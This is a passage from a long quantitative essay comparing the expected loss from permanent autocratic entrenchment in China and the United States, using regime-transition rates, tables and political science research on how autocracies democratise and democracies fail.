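Over periods longer than a lifetime, "per person" means per member of a population of constant size. However large T becomes, the gap never exceeds (D − A)/s, which is 0.5/0.015, or 33.3 units, because the American head start adds at most 1/s, or about 67, years of democracy, each worth 0.5 more than a year of autocracy. The loss itself has no upper limit, because once the head start has faded, both countries lose about 0.43 units per person per year for as long as the regime lasts.

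| Time horizon | Loss per person, China | Loss per person, United States | Total loss, China (billions) | Total loss, United States (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 years | 9.9 | 27.5 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| 100 years | 26.1 | 52.0 | 36.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 years | 411.1 | 444.4 | 575.6 | 151.1 |

The yearly loss in China overtakes the American one after about 9 years, but the larger American losses before then keep the American total higher until just under 18 years. China therefore ranks first only over horizons longer than that.

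The difference between the totals has two parts. China has 1.06 billion more people than the United States, and these additional people each suffer the Chinese loss, which raises China's total. This is partly offset because each of the 340 million Americans loses more than a Chinese citizen does. Over 100 years, the additional people account for 27.6 billion units and the additional loss per American for 8.8 billion. The American part can never exceed 0.34 × 33.3, or 11.3 billion, while the Chinese part grows without limit. In the long run, the ratio of the totals approaches the ratio of the populations, 4.1, so population again determines the ranking.

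The frozen baseline is the special case in which λ and μ are both zero. The head start then never fades, so the United States has the larger loss at every horizon. Over a century, the frozen baseline gives a loss of 14 billion units in China and 20.4 billion in the United States. The expected path reverses the ranking, with a loss of 36.5 billion in China and 17.7 billion in the United States. Relative to the expected path, the frozen baseline overstates the American loss by about 15% and understates the Chinese loss by more than half.

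Some people discount future losses instead of using a horizon with a sharp cut-off, so that each year counts for a fixed percentage less than the year before. With the values above, the United States comes first only at a discount rate of more than about 11% a year, at which a loss ten years away counts for about a third as much as the same loss today. A constant yearly risk of human extinction would have the same effect as a discount rate, and would also have to be about 11% to change the ranking. A competing lock-in, a different permanent outcome that would have overtaken the country anyway, could also end the comparison early, but it needs a separate model.

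### When the United States stays first

Headcount decides in the long run because both countries end up with the same democratic share. Someone who thinks that American democracy is unusually secure, or that Chinese autocracy is, will reject that. Suppose the United States were certain to stay a democracy. It would then lose 0.204 billion units every year. If China's long-run democratic share is π, it would eventually lose

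1.4 × (0.1 + 0.5π) = 0.14 + 0.7π

The American loss is larger only if π is less than 0.064/0.7, or about 9%. With μ at 0.005, a share that low requires λ to be about 0.0005, which means an autocratic China would take 2,000 years on average to become a democracy.

The threshold is lower still if American democracy could fail. If the long-run American share were two thirds, China's share would have to be only about 1% for China to come first. If the American share were below 62%, China would come first in the long run even with no chance of becoming a democracy, because the certain loss of A − L by its 1.4 billion people would exceed the expected American loss.

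Keeping the United States first therefore requires deep pessimism about Chinese democracy, even for someone confident in American democracy. If the United States were certain to remain democratic and China kept the example's transition rates, the American lead would last about 20 years instead of 18.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The yearly losses are the initial ones, before either regime has had time to change, so they match the frozen baseline.

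| Changed input | Yearly loss at the start, China (billions) | Yearly loss at the start, United States (billions) | United States leads in total loss for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.204 | 18 years |
| D = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.136 | no time |
| D = 2 | 0.14 | 0.544 | 42 years |
| A = 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.204 | no time |
| L = 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.238 | no time |
| L = 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 56 years |
| λ = 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.204 | 66 years |
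| λ = 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.204 | 6 years |
| μ = 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.204 | 19 years |
| μ = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.204 | 14 years |

With L = 0.5, entrenched rule is no worse than ordinary autocracy, so Chinese people lose nothing at first. Their total loss still overtakes the American loss after 56 years, because China would otherwise have some chance of becoming a democracy.

The rate at which democracies fail makes little difference. A democracy has a 98% chance of lasting 20 uninterrupted years if its yearly risk of failure is 0.1%, and a 90% chance if the risk is 0.5%. Either way, Americans lose almost as much over those 20 years as they would if their democracy were certain to survive. The rate at which autocracies become democracies (λ) matters much more, because it determines how soon China's 1.4 billion people would also have a democracy to lose. Lowering λ from 1% to 0.2% a year extends the American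 lead from 18 years to 66.

Changing D, A or L changes λ, and even small changes can remove the American lead altogether. If democracy is worth 0.8 instead of 1, the two countries start almost level, with China slightly ahead from the first day. Doubling the value of a democratic year keeps the United States ahead for only 42 years. A higher D also raises the value of the democratic future that China might have had.

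All these results assume fixed populations. Under the United Nations' projections for 2100, the 24% threshold would rise to about two thirds. With those projections and the main example's rates and values, the two countries' yearly losses in 2100 would be nearly equal, at about 0.2 billion units each. China's cumulative loss by that date would still be larger, though population size might later put the United States first.

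The American projection may be too high. *The Demographic Outlook* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) projects only 364 million people in 2056. *U.S. faces likely population loss for first time in nation's history* (Mann, 2026) reports on a new analysis that projects a sustained decline and attributes it to the Trump administration's immigration policies. If the United States had 340 million people in 2100 and the Chinese projection stayed the same, the threshold would be about 53%.

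### Where two states and constant rates mislead

Many countries are neither full democracies nor full autocracies, and political scientists often add a category for them. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes*, derive the long-run shares of democracies and semi-democracies from transition rates, much as λ/(λ + μ) does for two regime types. Epstein, Bates and colleagues divided regimes into autocracies, partial democracies and full democracies, and found that partial democracies were the most volatile and the hardest to predict. If China left autocracy, it might spend decades in this middle group or fall back into autocracy.

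Klimm's model uses 21 grades of regime, from full autocracy to full democracy. In the long run, 46% of countries in the model are full democracies, 26% are partial democracies and 28% are autocracies. If a year in a partial democracy is worth 0.75, halfway between D and A, the average year is worth about 0.80, compared with 0.83 in the two-state example. The long-run loss per person then falls from 0.43 to 0.40 units a year. It falls by the same amount in China and the United States, so their long-run ranking stays the same.

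Assuming constant rates is a more serious simplification. In *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics*, Pirker-Diaz, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used expert ratings of elections, free expression and freedom of association in more than 170 countries from 1900 to 2021. They grouped countries with similar ratings and measured how far each group moved over the next few years. Full democracies changed little, and usually gradually. Electoral autocracies, where a ruling party holds elections it controls, were typically stable for long periods, then changed suddenly and greatly. The paper's example is Albania under one-party rule during the Cold War. A narrow band of autocracies between these stable ones and the hybrid regimes changed quickly.

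A single λ for all autocracies therefore averages regimes that are about to fall with stable ones. If China is stable, its λ could be close to zero for some time and much higher later. Suppose China had no chance of becoming a democracy for 20 years and a 1% yearly chance after that. The United States would then lead for about 47 years. The 20-year delay adds almost 30 years to the American lead because the United States builds up a larger early difference in that time, but China still overtakes it in the end.

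Klimm names two further limits of the approach. Rates based on the past two centuries may overstate the future chance of democratisation, since democracy did well in that period, probably because incomes rose so much. The model also treats countries as independent, although regimes have often changed in waves, as when European democracies fell in the 1930s and communist governments fell at the end of the Cold War. This second limit matters less here, because an expected loss depends on each country's own chance of being a democracy at each date, not on whether China and the United States would change together or separately.

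### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a different way to break down the same kind of loss. They ask how much a condition matters while it lasts, how long it lasts, and how much of it would have occurred anyway. Their framework applies to any feature of the world, such as autocracy in a particular country, and any event that affects it. Let T be the feature's duration if the event happens and V the total value it contributes, which is negative for something bad. Let ΔT and ΔV be the changes that the event makes to them. Then

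Significance = ΔV/ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT/T

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV, the change in value that the event causes. In the paper's example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods if it were present. Without the event, it would be present only in the middle two periods, and the event adds the first and the last. Persistence is 4, the number of periods in which the feature is present if the event happens. Contingency is 0.5, because two of those four periods depend on the event. Significance is the average value of the two added periods, (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The product is 4.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 9, which equals the total value of the added periods.

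The natural feature to compare is autocracy of any kind, whether ordinary or entrenched. Contingency is then the share of the autocratic years under entrenchment that the country would otherwise have spent as a democracy. Over 100 years without entrenchment, the two-state model gives an expected 68 autocratic years for China and 16 for the United States, so contingency is 0.32 for China and 0.84 for the United States. Over 1,000 years, the figures are 0.62 and 0.69, and both approach two thirds as the horizon grows. Entrenchment would therefore change much less in China than in the United States over the first century, but only slightly less over the first millennium.

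For China, the significance of entrenchment comes out worse than the value of any single year in the model. Measured against a democratic year, a year of ordinary autocracy is worth −0.5 and a year of entrenched autocracy −0.6. A century of entrenchment therefore contributes −60 units per person. Without entrenchment, China's 68 expected years of ordinary autocracy would have contributed −33.9. The difference is the loss of 26.1 units in the earlier table, and dividing it by the 32 added years of autocracy gives a significance of −0.81 a year. This loss includes the extra harshness of the 68 years that would have been autocratic anyway, but the formula divides it by only the 32 added years. MacAskill and colleagues warn that their basic version makes most intuitive sense when the event adds time to a feature without changing its value in the time it would have existed regardless. Entrenchment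 adds years of autocracy and also makes the years that would have been autocratic anyway worse.

The three factors cannot give the loss at all if China would certainly have stayed autocratic. Entrenchment then adds no autocratic years, so ΔT and contingency are both zero. Yet each person still loses 0.1 units a year, or 10 over the century, because entrenched rule is worse than ordinary autocracy. Significance would be −10 divided by zero, which is undefined. Someone who looked only at contingency would wrongly conclude that nothing had been lost.

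A milder version of this problem affects calculations under uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues describe two methods. The first calculates the three factors for each possible course of events and averages the resulting changes in value. The second puts expected values into the formulas from the start. With λ at 0.01, China has a 37% chance of staying autocratic for the whole century, and in all those cases the first method would divide by zero. The figures of 0.32 and 0.84 avoid this because they use expected durations.

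Their alternative version redefines two of the factors:

Significance = V/T

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔV/V

Significance now depends only on what happens after the event, and contingency measures the share of the feature's value, rather than its duration, that the event accounts for. If China was certain to stay autocratic, significance is −60/100, or −0.6, persistence is 100, and contingency is −10/−60, or one sixth. The product of the three is −10, the correct loss.

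| Contingency | China, 100 years | United States, 100 years | China, 1,000 years | United States, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version (duration) | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Alternative version (value) | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The alternative figures are higher because they include the extra harshness of years that would have been autocratic anyway. China's score rises most because China would have had more of those years. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the alternative version makes contingency harder to estimate. The basic version needs only a forecast of how long China would remain autocratic, while the alternative also needs values for D, A and L.

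Splitting the feature in two leaves the simpler estimate unchanged. In the framework, an event can affect several features, and we can add their values if they do not overlap. One feature is the lack of democracy, which reduces value by 0.5 units a year and has a contingency of 0.32 in China over a century. The other is the extra harshness of entrenched rule, which reduces value by 0.1 units a year and has a contingency of 1, because by definition it would not have occurred without entrenchment. For China, the losses per person are 0.5 × 100 × 0.32, or about 16 units, and 0.1 × 100 × 1, or 10 units, for the same total of 26. In the United States the corresponding losses are 42 and 10. The loss from harshness is the same in both countries, so the difference between an American's total loss and a Chinese citizen's comes entirely from the democratic years each could have expected.

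These losses measure only what MacAskill and colleagues call the importance of a problem, which they distinguish from how easy it is to solve and how much work other people are already doing on it. In the example, the total loss over a century is 36.5 billion units in China and 17.7 billion in the United States, so lowering the chance of entrenchment by one percentage point in China is worth as much as lowering it by 2.1 points in the United States. If lowering the chance by one point costs less than about half as much in the United States as in China, a government or charity should start with the United States, even though the loss in China would be larger.

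## Would China become democratic if its regime were not entrenched?

The worked example assumed that an autocracy has a 1% chance each year of becoming a democracy, and the ranking depended heavily on that rate, λ. But 1% is a rough figure for autocracies in general, and China's ruling party is better organised and has lasted longer than most. Since the People's Republic has never become a democracy, we have to estimate its rate from other countries, from theories about why autocracies end, and from the Party's own record. AI might help even an ordinary autocracy survive, but these estimates exclude that effect because they are based on a world without advanced AI.

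### How often autocracies become democracies

Autocracies fall fairly often, but another autocracy usually replaces them. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. They define a regime by its rules about who can lead and who can influence the leader. By this definition, Iran went from one autocratic regime to another in 1979, when clerics replaced the shah and his circle. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of President Anwar Sadat because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle.

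These figures imply a rough value for λ. Geddes and colleagues count 54 dictatorships as still in power in 2010, so about 226 regimes ended in the 4,587 country-years in the data, or 4.9% a year. (A country-year is one country observed for one year.) Slightly fewer than half of the endings led to democracy. If the share was 45%, λ was about 2.2% a year.

An older count gives a similar estimate. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski et al., 1996) recorded 50 transitions to democracy in 4,318 country-years, covering 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Only dictatorships can make that transition, so λ depends on how many of those country-years were spent under dictatorship. If between half and two thirds were, λ was between 1.7% and 2.3% a year. Klimm's lower figure of about 1% comes from data that begin in 1800 and applies only to full autocracies.

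Some kinds of autocracy last much longer than others. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. China belongs with the dominant-party regimes, in which a party controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. These lasted about as long as a typical unbroken spell of autocracy, which by one measure has a median length of 23 years, equivalent to a failure rate of about 3% a year. Fewer than half of these failures led to democracy over the whole period, but about two thirds did after 1990. Multiplying the failure rate by these shares gives a λ of roughly 1.3% to 2% for dominant-party regimes.

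The way a regime ends also affects what follows. Nearly three quarters of the regimes that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those ended by a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion. More than 60% of dominant-party regimes ended by force, so the collapse of the Chinese Communist Party would not guarantee a democratic China.

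### Why ruling parties last, especially revolutionary ones

Geddes, in *What do we know about democratization after 20 years*, compares the factions of a ruling party to hunters who can catch a stag only if they stay together. A faction that leaves to form an opposition loses the jobs and money that come with membership, so each faction does better by staying. Party regimes also tend to offer critics a place in the regime. Officers in a military government, by contrast, can hand over power and return to their careers in the barracks.

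Beatriz Magaloni gives another reason in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*. A dictator can promise allies a share of power and later take it back, so allies who expect this have a motive to move against the dictator first. A party that controls promotions makes the promise more believable, because loyal members can expect to rise even if the dictator would prefer otherwise.

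Parties that won power in a revolution have further advantages. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that years of violent struggle leave a united leadership, an army that the party built itself, and few landowners, churches or old officers who could organise resistance. The Chinese Communist Party fits this description. It fought a civil war until 1949. The People's Liberation Army still answers to the Party, and in 1989 it obeyed an order to clear protesters from central Beijing. But the founders' unity fades as they die, and the Soviet Communist Party, which also came to power in a revolution, lost power after 74 years.

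The end of the Cold War was the hardest test that communist parties have faced. Of the 16 communist countries in 1988, Geddes and colleagues count five that ceased to exist within a few years and one, Afghanistan, that fell to warlords. Of the other ten, five became democracies and the old regime survived in five, including China.

### Does getting richer make a country democratic?

Modernisation theory predicts that countries become democratic as their people grow richer and better educated. If it is right, China's λ should be higher than the average for autocracies and still rising. Researchers agree that rich countries are more often democracies but have disagreed for decades about why.

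Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that dictatorships fall for many reasons, which have little to do with income, but that income affects whether the new democracy survives. Poor democracies often collapse, while rich ones hardly ever do, so rich countries that happen to become democratic stay that way. After enough time, most rich countries are democracies, even if growth never made any dictatorship more likely to fall.

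Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in *Endogenous Democratization* (2003) that data starting in 1950 miss the most important cases, because most of the countries that industrialised early were already democracies by then. The rich dictatorships left in the sample were those that had resisted democratisation. When Boix and Stokes extended the data back to the nineteenth century, they found that higher income did make a transition to democracy more likely. Epstein and colleagues, who classified regimes into three types, also found support for modernisation theory.

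Acemoglu and colleagues raised a different objection in *Income and Democracy*. Sweden is richer and more democratic than Egypt, but the two countries differ in many other ways that might explain both facts. When the researchers instead tested whether each country became more democratic as its own income rose, the link between income and democracy in the postwar data disappeared. Over 500 years, countries whose incomes grew more did become more democratic, but this link also weakened or vanished when the researchers accounted for the historical conditions that had set countries on different paths. On this view, China's growth since 1978 is weak evidence about its political future.

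Daniel Treisman's work helps to reconcile these findings. He found that higher income does lead to democracy, but over 10 to 20 years and mostly after a dictator has left office (Treisman 2015). In the short run, growth helps the ruler stay in power. Long-serving rulers are also rarely reformers, because reformers tend either to democratise or to lose power quickly. In China, for example, the Party removed its two most reform-minded leaders, Hu Yaobang and then Zhao Ziyang, in the 1980s. In a later review, Treisman (2020) writes that development predisposes a country to democracy, but that the change needs a trigger, such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a change of leader.

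Democratisation often results from rulers' mistakes. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that in more than two thirds, the rulers were trying to prevent it. They called elections they then lost, started wars they could not win, or began limited reforms that got out of control, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. At most a third of the cases fit theories in which rulers share power deliberately, for example to avoid a revolution.

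If Treisman is right, we cannot infer λ from China's growth rate, because the timing of a democratic breakthrough depends on leaders' mistakes and deaths. China is rich enough for a breakthrough to be plausible, but the changes of leader in 2002 and 2012 did not produce one. Those were orderly handovers inside a strong party, and the next may be less orderly.

### Rowen's forecast

In a 1996 article in *The National Interest*, Henry Rowen of Stanford University used modernisation theory to predict that by 2015 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, would call China at least "Partly Free". He defended the forecast in *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001), and *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007) predicted a "Free" rating by 2025. Freedom House rated every country above a certain income as at least Partly Free, and Rowen saw no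 reason why China should be an exception if its economy and schools kept improving.

When Rowen renewed the forecast in 2007, China's civil-liberties rating had improved only from 7, the worst possible, to 6, and its political-rights rating was still 7. Rowen pointed to changes in personal liberties, the legal system, the media and village elections. The political scientist Minxin Pei replied in *How Will China Democratize* that it was too early to name a date and more useful to ask how the change might happen. He also warned against underestimating the Party's skill at holding on to power.

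Both dates have passed, and Freedom House still rates China "Not Free". Part of the error may lie in how Rowen applied the theory. *The Longest March* (2018) reran his model and found that it did not predict a democratic China before 2030–35. Others have remained optimistic. Bruce Gilley argued in *Why China Is Ripe For a Democratic Transition* (2019) that China was trying to run an upper-middle-income economy with a political system built for a poor country, and that part of the elite was unhappy with President Xi Jinping.

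The failed forecast is only weak evidence about λ. If China had a 2% chance of democratising each year, it would still have had a 56% chance of remaining undemocratic for the 29 years from 1996 to 2025. At 0.2% a year, that chance would have been 94%, so the outcome favours the lower rate by less than two to one. The outcome is much stronger evidence against the idea that a country's income determines the decade in which it becomes free.

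### Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Russia

Optimists about China usually point to Taiwan, which shows that neither Chinese culture nor a disciplined ruling party makes democracy impossible. The Nationalist Party (Kuomintang), which lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law for 38 years. President Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law in 1987, after opponents founded an illegal party and the government tolerated it. Chiang died a few months later, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, carried reform much further. Taiwan elected its president directly for the first time in 1996, and the Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000. Taiwan now scores 93 out of 100 with Freedom House, according to Taiwan News (2026).

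South Korea also democratised in 1987, but less smoothly. Mass protests that June forced a military-backed government to accept a direct presidential election. The V-Dem project surveys thousands of experts on how countries are governed. Its annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), gives South Korea 0.74 and Taiwan 0.70 on a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1.

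But both governments depended on the United States for protection and had reason to care about American opinion, whereas China has no such patron. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, could also expect to do well in free elections, and it has since returned to office. The Chinese Communist Party might expect to lose much more by democratizing, given its violent past and the restiveness of Xinjiang and Tibet.

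Singapore is richer than either, and the People's Action Party has governed it since 1959. Opposition candidates can win seats in its elections, and V-Dem still places it in the upper half of the world's countries. A small city-state is a poor model for governing 1.4 billion people, but Singapore's record is a reason not to assume that wealth is enough to make a country democratic.

After communist rule ended, Russia held competitive elections in the 1990s, but democracy did not last, and V-Dem now places the country in the bottom tenth, alongside China. A similar risk of relapse would change the Chinese baseline. With λ at 1%, raising the relapse rate μ from 0.5% to 2% would cut the long-run democratic share from 67% to 33%. Przeworski's findings give some reason to expect the lower rate, since China would become democratic at a much higher income than most countries have. However, Russia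 was not poor by world standards either, though its economy was collapsing at the time.

### China in 2026

No measure suggests that a transition has begun. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives China 9 points out of 100, the same as the year before and slightly below Russia's 12. China scores 11 out of 60 for civil liberties and −2 out of 40 for political rights. The political rights score is negative because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change a region's ethnic make-up, and it took 3 points from China for policies in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia.

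Some opposition remains in China. Freedom House reports that local civic and labour protests increased in 2025, and a school bullying case in Sichuan led to a violent confrontation between crowds and police. But nearly everyone who has tried to found an independent party is in prison, under house arrest or abroad. Swissinfo reports that Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after years of what he called "illiberal democracy". Chinese citizens have no national election in which they could remove their leaders.

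The global trend is unfavourable too. Nord and colleagues count 18 countries that were democratising in 2025, down from 27 in 2005, and 44 that were becoming more autocratic. Autocracies rarely begin to democratise, but about 70% of those that do succeed.

A more likely source of change is the succession to Xi, who has led the Party since 2012 and broke with a two-term limit in 2022. 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that he is preparing for a fourth term with no heir and with a leadership thinned by his purges. *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (Yang, 2026) describes the general problem that a dictator needs a successor but cannot safely tolerate one. The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. On 24 November 2026, the state news agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai,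 whom some observers had considered a possible successor.

It is hard to say whether Xi's dominance raises or lowers λ. Freedom House judges that he has more personal power than any Chinese leader in decades, which makes the regime somewhat less like a typical party regime and more like a personal dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues found that the median personal or military regime lasted only 8 years, and that about half of the personal regimes that have fallen since 1990 led to democracy. Applied literally, these figures would give a λ above 4%. That is too high for China, because many of these regimes ruled poor countries and had no strong party to take over when the dictator fell. But a succession fight is the kind of situation in which leaders make the mistakes Treisman describes.

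### Change without elections

The two-state model treats everything short of democracy as one condition, but China has changed a great deal without becoming democratic. Under Mao Zedong, the state decided where most people lived and worked. By the 2000s, Chinese citizens could choose jobs, start businesses and travel abroad. A future leadership might go further and allow more independent courts and a freer press, but not national elections.

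Such a change would raise A, the value of a year under ordinary autocracy, but not λ. In the worked example, raising A from 0.5 to 0.6 doubled China's immediate loss from entrenchment. A 20% chance of being a democracy would have the same effect. Even someone certain that China will never hold free elections could therefore expect its people to lose a good deal from entrenchment.

China could also become more repressive without becoming permanently so. In July 2025 the government launched a trial version of a national digital identity system, which rights defenders fear will help the government track people across every online platform. In the example, if A fell to 0.4, ordinary autocracy would be no better than the entrenched kind, and the whole loss would come from losing the chance of democracy.

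The direction of change may also affect λ. Limited reforms have often run out of control, so a more liberal autocracy is probably more likely to become a democracy. China's current leadership seems to have drawn this lesson from the Soviet collapse, and its fear of losing control makes liberalisation less likely under Xi, and perhaps under any successor he chooses.

### A range for λ

The Party has now ruled for 77 years without a transition to democracy. The chance of this would be 21% if λ were 2%, 46% if it were 1%, and 86% if it were 0.2%. The record is therefore evidence for the low rates, though too weak to rule out the high ones.

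Bayesian updating, a method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines this record with what we know about other countries. Suppose that before looking at China we expect a λ of 2%, as in the postwar data, but are very unsure. We can express this with an exponential distribution, which allows any positive rate but makes high ones progressively less likely. After T years without a transition, the expected rate is

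1/(50 + T)

With no years of evidence, the estimated rate is 1/50, or 2%. With 77 years, it falls to 1/127, or about 0.8%, and there is an 80% chance that the true rate is between about 0.1% and 1.8%.

Adding other communist regimes lowers the estimate. China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea had a combined 175 country-years between 1991 and 2025, and none became a democracy. Using those years instead of China's 77 gives an expected rate of 0.4%. But this count leaves out 1989 and 1990, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, so 0.4% is probably too low.

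The chance of at least one transition within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. The last column of the table shows how long the total American loss would exceed the Chinese loss if the other values are those in the worked example.

| Yearly rate (λ) | Chance within 25 years | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years | United States leads in total loss for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
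| 0.2% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 66 years |
| 0.5% | 12% | 22% | 39% | 33 years |
| 0.8% | 18% | 33% | 55% | 22 years |
| 1% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 18 years |
| 2% | 39% | 63% | 86% | 9 years |

These are the chances that China becomes a democracy at some point during the period. The chance that it is still one at the end is lower, because the new democracy might fail.

Treating the average rate as known would overstate the chance of a transition. With the exponential distribution for the annual rate, the chance of a transition within t years is t/(127 + t), which is 28% over 50 years and 44% over 100. A fixed rate of 0.8% a year gives 33% and 55%. The estimates differ because each decade without a transition would be further evidence that the true rate is low.

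A defensible range for λ is 0.2% to 2% a year, with a central estimate of about 0.8%. The upper end is the rate for postwar autocracies in general, and it would apply to China if wealth, education and an unsettled succession cancel out the advantages of a revolutionary party. The lower end implies an average wait of 500 years, and it would be right if the Party has learned to avoid the mistakes that brought down other autocracies.

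The range is wide partly because China has few close parallels. Only a handful of revolutionary parties have lasted as long, and most of those that fell did so in a single wave, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The studies of income also disagree about whether China's growth should raise the estimate.

The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it is 0.2% a year for the next 15 years while Xi or a chosen successor is in control, 3% during a troubled decade after that, and 0.5% from then on. The chance of democracy within 50 years is then 37%, about the same as with a constant rate of 0.9%. But the chance within the first 15 years is only 3%, compared with 13% at the constant rate.

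## Would the United States stay democratic without an AI-enabled takeover?

The worked example assumed that American democracy has a 0.5% chance of failing each year (μ) and that the United States starts out fully democratic. Political scientists dispute both assumptions. Some argue that a country so rich, with such a long history of elections, has almost no chance of becoming an autocracy, while others think it is already becoming one. The baseline also depends on how long a failure lasts, since far less is lost if democracy returns within five years than if it disappears for a century. As with China, the estimates leave out advanced AI and cover only the ways democracies have ended so far.

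### The record of rich and old democracies

Przeworski's best-known finding is that no democracy had ever failed in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level before its 1976 coup (Kaufman, *Democratic Resilience in the United States*). *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) updated the record, using different prices. Leaving aside foreign occupations, it found that no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. American income per person was $55,000 in 2018. Most failures happened in countries that were both poor and new to democracy. On one measure, 73% occurred where income was below $10,000 and democracy was less than 20 years old.

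Treisman then estimated the risk for individual countries with survival models, which medical researchers also use to estimate how long patients with particular characteristics will live. His models relate a democracy's yearly risk of failure to its income, economic growth, years of democratic experience, past breakdowns, neighbours and current rating, among other things. He fitted them to several databases that define democracy differently. The results for the United States, from the latest data he had, were:

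| What counts as failure | Yearly risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below the democracy threshold of Polity, a long-running American database | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Ceasing to be a democracy in V-Dem's data | 0.07% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Losing Freedom House's "Free" rating | 0.6% | 1 in 170 |
| Ceasing to be an electoral democracy in the Lexical Index, which records basic facts about elections | 0.00002% | 1 in 5 million |

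The Freedom House figure is the highest partly because a country can lose its "Free" rating and still be a democracy by other definitions. On the Polity measure, democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the risk to 11%, the same as Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup.

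These models are good at picking out fragile democracies. When Treisman fitted them to data up to 2017, four of the seven countries that stopped being democracies in 2019 and 2020 were among the 20 he ranked most at risk. But this test cannot show whether the safest countries have a risk of 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 200, because no country that looked that safe has ever stopped being a democracy.

The sample of rich democracies is also small. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on the blog Skeptonomics, makes this point about an estimate of Przeworski's that used 1,076 democracy-years. Even if none of those years ended in failure, the true annual risk could be as high as 0.28%, because a risk of that size would produce no failures 5% of the time. Rich democracies also share recessions, alliances and political fashions, so 1,076 years contain much less information than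 1,076 independent trials. The post suggests an annual risk of 0.2% to 1%. It is a weak source, but the reasoning is sound.

The income ceiling has also risen. On every measure Treisman used, the richest country to fall below the threshold did so between 2014 and 2018. Depending on the measure, that country was Malaysia, Poland, Hungary or Turkey. This is partly because the world has grown richer. But elected leaders now dismantle more democracies from within than coups overthrow, and *Prospects for Democratic Breakdown in the United States* argues that several American institutions make it easier for leaders to do this. They include gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) and an Electoral College that can give the presidency to the loser of the popular vote.

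Treisman's estimates also predate Donald Trump's second term. His models use a country's current rating as an input, so the estimated risk would rise if that rating fell. In the V-Dem version, a 0.1 drop in the electoral democracy index multiplies the risk by about 3.6, which would raise the US figure from 0.07% to roughly 0.25%.

### Three measures of American democracy

V-Dem's latest assessment is the most pessimistic. Its liberal democracy index covers the quality of elections and the freedoms they require, the limits that legislatures and courts place on the executive, and the equal protection of civil liberties. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The fall in 2025 was the largest one-year drop in V-Dem's American data, which begin in 1789, and it took the country from 20th to 51st in the world. V-Dem no longer classes the United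 States as a liberal democracy, but it does not class it as an autocracy either.

The score for Congress's ability to check the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The electoral scores were more stable, but V-Dem's experts reassess a country's elections only in years when it holds them, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote.

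Freedom House gave the United States 81 out of 100 for 2025, down from 84, and kept its rating at "Free". The country had scored 93 in 2005. Outside analysts propose these scores, and advisers and staff review them. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October 2026, places government accountability and media freedom in its most worrying category, "serious concern", and lists elections as "under pressure".

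The third measure is a survey of political scientists. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 568 of them gave American democracy an average of 60 out of 100 in July, up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 they gave just before Trump returned to office. The experts had recently given Canada 88 and Poland 63. When asked to choose a description of the American system, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks. Only 1% thought Americans could no longer vote their rulers out.

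Freedom House and V-Dem disagree partly because they combine scores differently. Freedom House adds up the scores on 25 questions, each worth up to four points, so a Congress that stops supervising the president can lower the country's total by only a few points. V-Dem partly multiplies its electoral and liberal scores, so a low score on one also reduces how much the other adds to the total.

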